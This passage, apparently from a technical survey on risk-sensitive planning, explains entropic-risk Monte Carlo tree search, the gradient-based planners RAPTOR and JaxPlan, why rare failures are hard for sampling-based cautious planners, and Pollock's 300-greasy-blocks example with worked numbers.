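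Plans that retry until they succeed contain loops, so a state's value can depend on itself, and a single upward pass is not enough to compute it. LAO\* extends AO\* to such plans by replacing the upward pass with a standard method for Markov decision processes, applied only to the part of the problem explored so far. Pimentel and Brem's plans have a fixed number of steps, so they don't need this.

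### Sampling outcomes instead of listing them

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) uses simulated runs instead of a list of outcomes. It needs a simulator that can produce a random next state, but it doesn't need the probabilities themselves. In each run, the program picks an action at every state it reaches, the simulator picks the outcome, and the program records the final result at every state along the way. It tends to pick actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

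Ordinary MCTS can solve Pimentel and Brem's problem if it scores each run by U(V) instead of V. In 2023, Hayes and colleagues extended this idea to costs that build up. Their program carries the running total in the state, so it can use any utility function.

Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, developed a version for exponential utility that does not have to track the total. For each action at each state, it keeps a list of the costs x₁ to xₙ that followed in n simulated runs. The estimated cost of the action is

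ρ = (1/β) ln[(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)) / n]

This is the entropic risk measure, written for costs, so lower is better. The program then picks the action with the lowest value of

ρ − K × √(√N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state and K sets the size of the bonus. Suppose K = 0.3 and the program has visited a state 100 times. One action has an estimated cost of 0.50 after 90 tries, and another has 0.56 after 10. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.26, so the program tries the second action again even though it looks worse.

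Santos and colleagues prove that the estimate at the starting state converges to the best possible value as the number of runs grows. They treat choosing an action at each state as choosing among slot machines whose payouts drift, because the program's choices further down the tree are still improving. They show that the estimates converge at the bottom of the tree first, then one level at a time upwards. In ordinary MCTS, the average over all runs through a state equals the weighted average of its actions' averages. Entropic estimates do not combine this way because they involve a logarithm, so the researchers also had to prove that the pooled value converges.

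Convergence can be slow for cautious users. For a single choice with costs between −C and C, the proven upper bound on the average error is proportional to e^(2βC)/√n. With C = 1, e^(2βC) is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 25.

The experiments went much better than this limit suggests. Santos and colleagues used three problems, rescaled so that total costs ran from 0 to 1, and allowed 5,000 simulated runs for each search. The first problem has four states and offers a choice between a medium cost and a gamble on a low or a high one. In the second, a robot crosses a small grid by a path with one slippery square or a cheaper path with three, and each slippery square has a 1% chance of sending it into a pit. In the third, a robot packs five groceries into bags, where heavy items may crush fragile ones and liquids may spill. This problem has roughly 20 billion states, too many for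 the exact method. The table gives the entropic cost over 500 trials:

| Problem | β | Exact method | Entropic search | Search that tracks past costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 5 | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.242 |
| Four states | 25 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.286 |
| Grid | 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.151 |
| Grid | 25 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.186 |
| Packing | 1 | – | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Packing | 25 | – | 0.068 | 0.072 |

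The entropic search did about as well as the exact method in 18 of 19 settings on the two smaller problems. The search that tracks past costs, adapted from Hayes and colleagues, sometimes did worse, probably because it splits each state into many versions with different cost totals. On the packing problem, the entropic search had 40 accidents in 500 trials at β = 1 and 7 at β = 25. The cost-tracking search had 40 and 5. This search is more general, and it still looks practical for a user with a different utility function.

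The program in these experiments used a fixed K = 0.3 instead of the constants in the proof, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

### Following a gradient

Tree search needs a manageable number of actions, but a robot that can set a valve to any position has too many. Patton, Jeong and colleagues introduced a planner for such problems, called RAPTOR, in *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs* (2022). It starts with a rough plan and repeatedly adjusts every action slightly in the direction that most increases utility.

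To find that direction, RAPTOR has to know how the result depends on each action, which is difficult when the result is random. It therefore draws the random disturbances in advance. If a robot at position s tries to move by a and drifts at random, its next position is s + a + σξ, where ξ is the random draw and σ sets the size of the drift. Once ξ is fixed, the position changes smoothly with a. RAPTOR simulates the plan under N sets of draws, giving total rewards v₁ to v_N, and calculates

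change in utility = w₁ × (change in v₁) + … + w_N × (change in v_N)

A risk-neutral planner gives every run the same weight. With exponential utility, the weight w is proportional to e^(−βv), so runs with low rewards count more. With CVaR, only the worst runs count. Pimentel and Brem's function, which Patton and colleagues did not test, would give weights proportional to V^(−R). At R = 0.5, a run ending at V = 0.01 would count ten times as much as one ending at V = 1. A run ending at V = 0 would have infinite weight, so the designer would have to add a small amount to every V.

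RAPTOR can produce a fixed list of actions or train a neural network that chooses each action from the current state. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal beyond a zone where its movements became erratic. The risk-neutral list led straight through the zone and usually missed the goal, while the cautious lists went around. In another test, RAPTOR controlled five linked reservoirs with random rainfall. The worst total reward for the risk-neutral planner was about −1,000 with a fixed list and −150 with a network. For a cautious network that penalised variance, the worst was about −4. Each problem took less than three minutes on an ordinary computer.

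Following a gradient can end at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. This seems to have happened in tests on the navigation problem, where a plan optimised for CVaR had a higher average reward than the risk-neutral plan. That would be impossible if the risk-neutral planner had found the true optimum.

RAPTOR also could not handle yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a generator is on. A later program, JaxPlan, replaces them with smooth approximations. For example, "if c then a, else b" becomes ca + (1 − c)b, where c can be any number between 0 and 1. A close approximation keeps the original problem's flat stretches and sudden jumps, where gradients are little help. A looser one is easier to optimise but may lead to a plan that works poorly in reality. pyRDDLGym's *Risk-aware planning with RAPTOR in JaxPlan* shows how to use RAPTOR's cautious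 objectives with JaxPlan.

In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, Aroosh and Taitler (2026) get past some of the flat stretches by adding random noise to the actions during optimisation. Before each update, the program uses a trial run to measure how strongly each action affects the total reward, then adds more noise to the actions with larger effects. This gave the best average reward on all six of their test problems. With 30 reservoirs, for instance, the average was −0.82 million, compared with −2.36 million for JaxPlan. They maximised only the average, so it is unclear how much the noise would help a cautious planner.

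A planner can also learn from recordings when nobody has written a model. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into a plausible sequence of future states. A second network predicts the range of returns that might follow, and the gradient of the CVaR of those returns steers the sequence as it forms. The user can change the level of caution without retraining. Gong reports higher returns, better worst cases and fewer safety violations than earlier methods on two sets of benchmarks.

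### Why rare failures are hard for cautious planners

Sampling works best when no single run has much effect on the estimate. A cautious planner's choice often depends on rare, very bad outcomes, and a sample may contain none of them. If a failure has probability 0.001, 1,000 independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose this failure costs 1 and success costs nothing. The table shows what a planner would estimate from 1,000 runs:

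| Failures seen | Chance of this | Average cost | Entropic cost at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.001 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.002 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.003 | 0.421 |

The true figures are those for one failure. If no failures occur in the runs, the risk-neutral planner's estimate is wrong by only 0.001, but the cautious planner's is wrong by 0.314. The cautious planner would then not accept a loss of 0.1 to avoid a risk that justifies a loss three times as large. The failure makes up 0.1% of the runs but contributes 96% of the average of e^(βx).

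Pimentel and Brem's function is less sensitive at moderate values of R. Its utilities run from 0 to 1, so missing this failure changes the expected utility by at most 0.001. The error matters when R is so high that most states have nearly equal utilities. Above about R = 0.99, for example, the planner should prefer a plan that is certain to give V = 0.9 over one that gives V = 1 but has a 0.001 chance of V = 0. If 1,000 runs included no failure, it would choose the second plan.

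CVaR has a related problem because it discards most of the sample. The worst 1% of 1,000 runs is only ten runs. Patton and colleagues found that RAPTOR had more trouble optimising CVaR when it used a small share of the runs, and suggested that discarding the rest might be the reason. Tests can also miss rare failures. Gong evaluated each method on 500 episodes, 100 for each of five random seeds. A failure that occurs in one episode in 1,000 would be absent from all 500 about 61% of the time.

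If the designer knows the probabilities, the planner can average over an action's listed outcomes exactly, as Pimentel and Brem's does, and use sampling only further down the tree. Another method, *importance sampling*, makes the simulator produce failures more often and then weights the results to correct for this. If a failure with a probability of 0.001 is simulated half the time, each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each success a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. A thousand runs then contain about 500 failures, and the estimate is much more accurate. For both methods, someone must know which failure to look for. A planner like Gong's, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, cannot produce examples of a failure that the recordings lack.

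### Three hundred greasy blocks

Pollock argues in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* that state-based planners can fail at problems that people find trivial. In the paper's example, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Each block removed earns $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only 10% of the time. The user has 300 chances to press a button and may pay $1 between presses to see which blocks are left.

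The best plan is to press each button once and never look. Pollock reports that everyone who tried the problem saw this immediately. But each block may be greasy or clean and on or off the table, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁸⁰) possible states. The planner can't see the grease, so it has to plan over its possible beliefs, of which there are more than 10⁷⁴⁴. The buttons can be pressed in 300! (about 10⁶¹⁴) orders, all equally good. Pollock argues that even a planner with perfect pruning would have to compare all these orders to make sure that none was better.

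That last step is mistaken. A first press removes the block with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it gains $53 on average. A repeated press can gain at most $8, because a block that remains after the first press must be greasy. No plan can therefore average more than 300 × $53 = $15,900, and pressing each button once achieves that. A planner that finds one such plan can stop without examining the other orders. A heuristic search that uses $53 for each remaining press as its optimistic estimate, and keeps extending the same plan when there are ties, would need to consider only about 300 options at each of 300 steps.

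Pollock also considers splitting the problem into 300 one-block problems. The best plan for a single block is to press, look, and press again until the block is gone. Combining 300 of these plans gives the wrong answer because there are not enough presses for them all. A designer could correct this by charging each small problem an extra $10 per press to reflect the shortage. A first press would still be worthwhile but a repeat would not, so the combined plan would be correct.

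Both solutions depend on a person noticing that the blocks don't affect one another and that presses are scarce. This is the stronger part of Pollock's argument, since people notice such things without being told. The paper claims that planners which build a plan from smaller parts, as BURIDAN does, deserve more attention, though it admits that no existing planner of that kind was adequate. It does not claim that state-based planners could never solve the problem.

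A curved utility function can make it harder to split a problem into parts. Exponential utility still allows splitting when the parts are independent, because the expected utility of the total is then a product with one factor for each part. At β = 0.01 per dollar, a first press is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of about $41, instead of $53, whatever happens to the other blocks. With V^(1−R), where V measures the total winnings, the value of removing one more block depends on how many others are removed, so the planner cannot treat the blocks separately.
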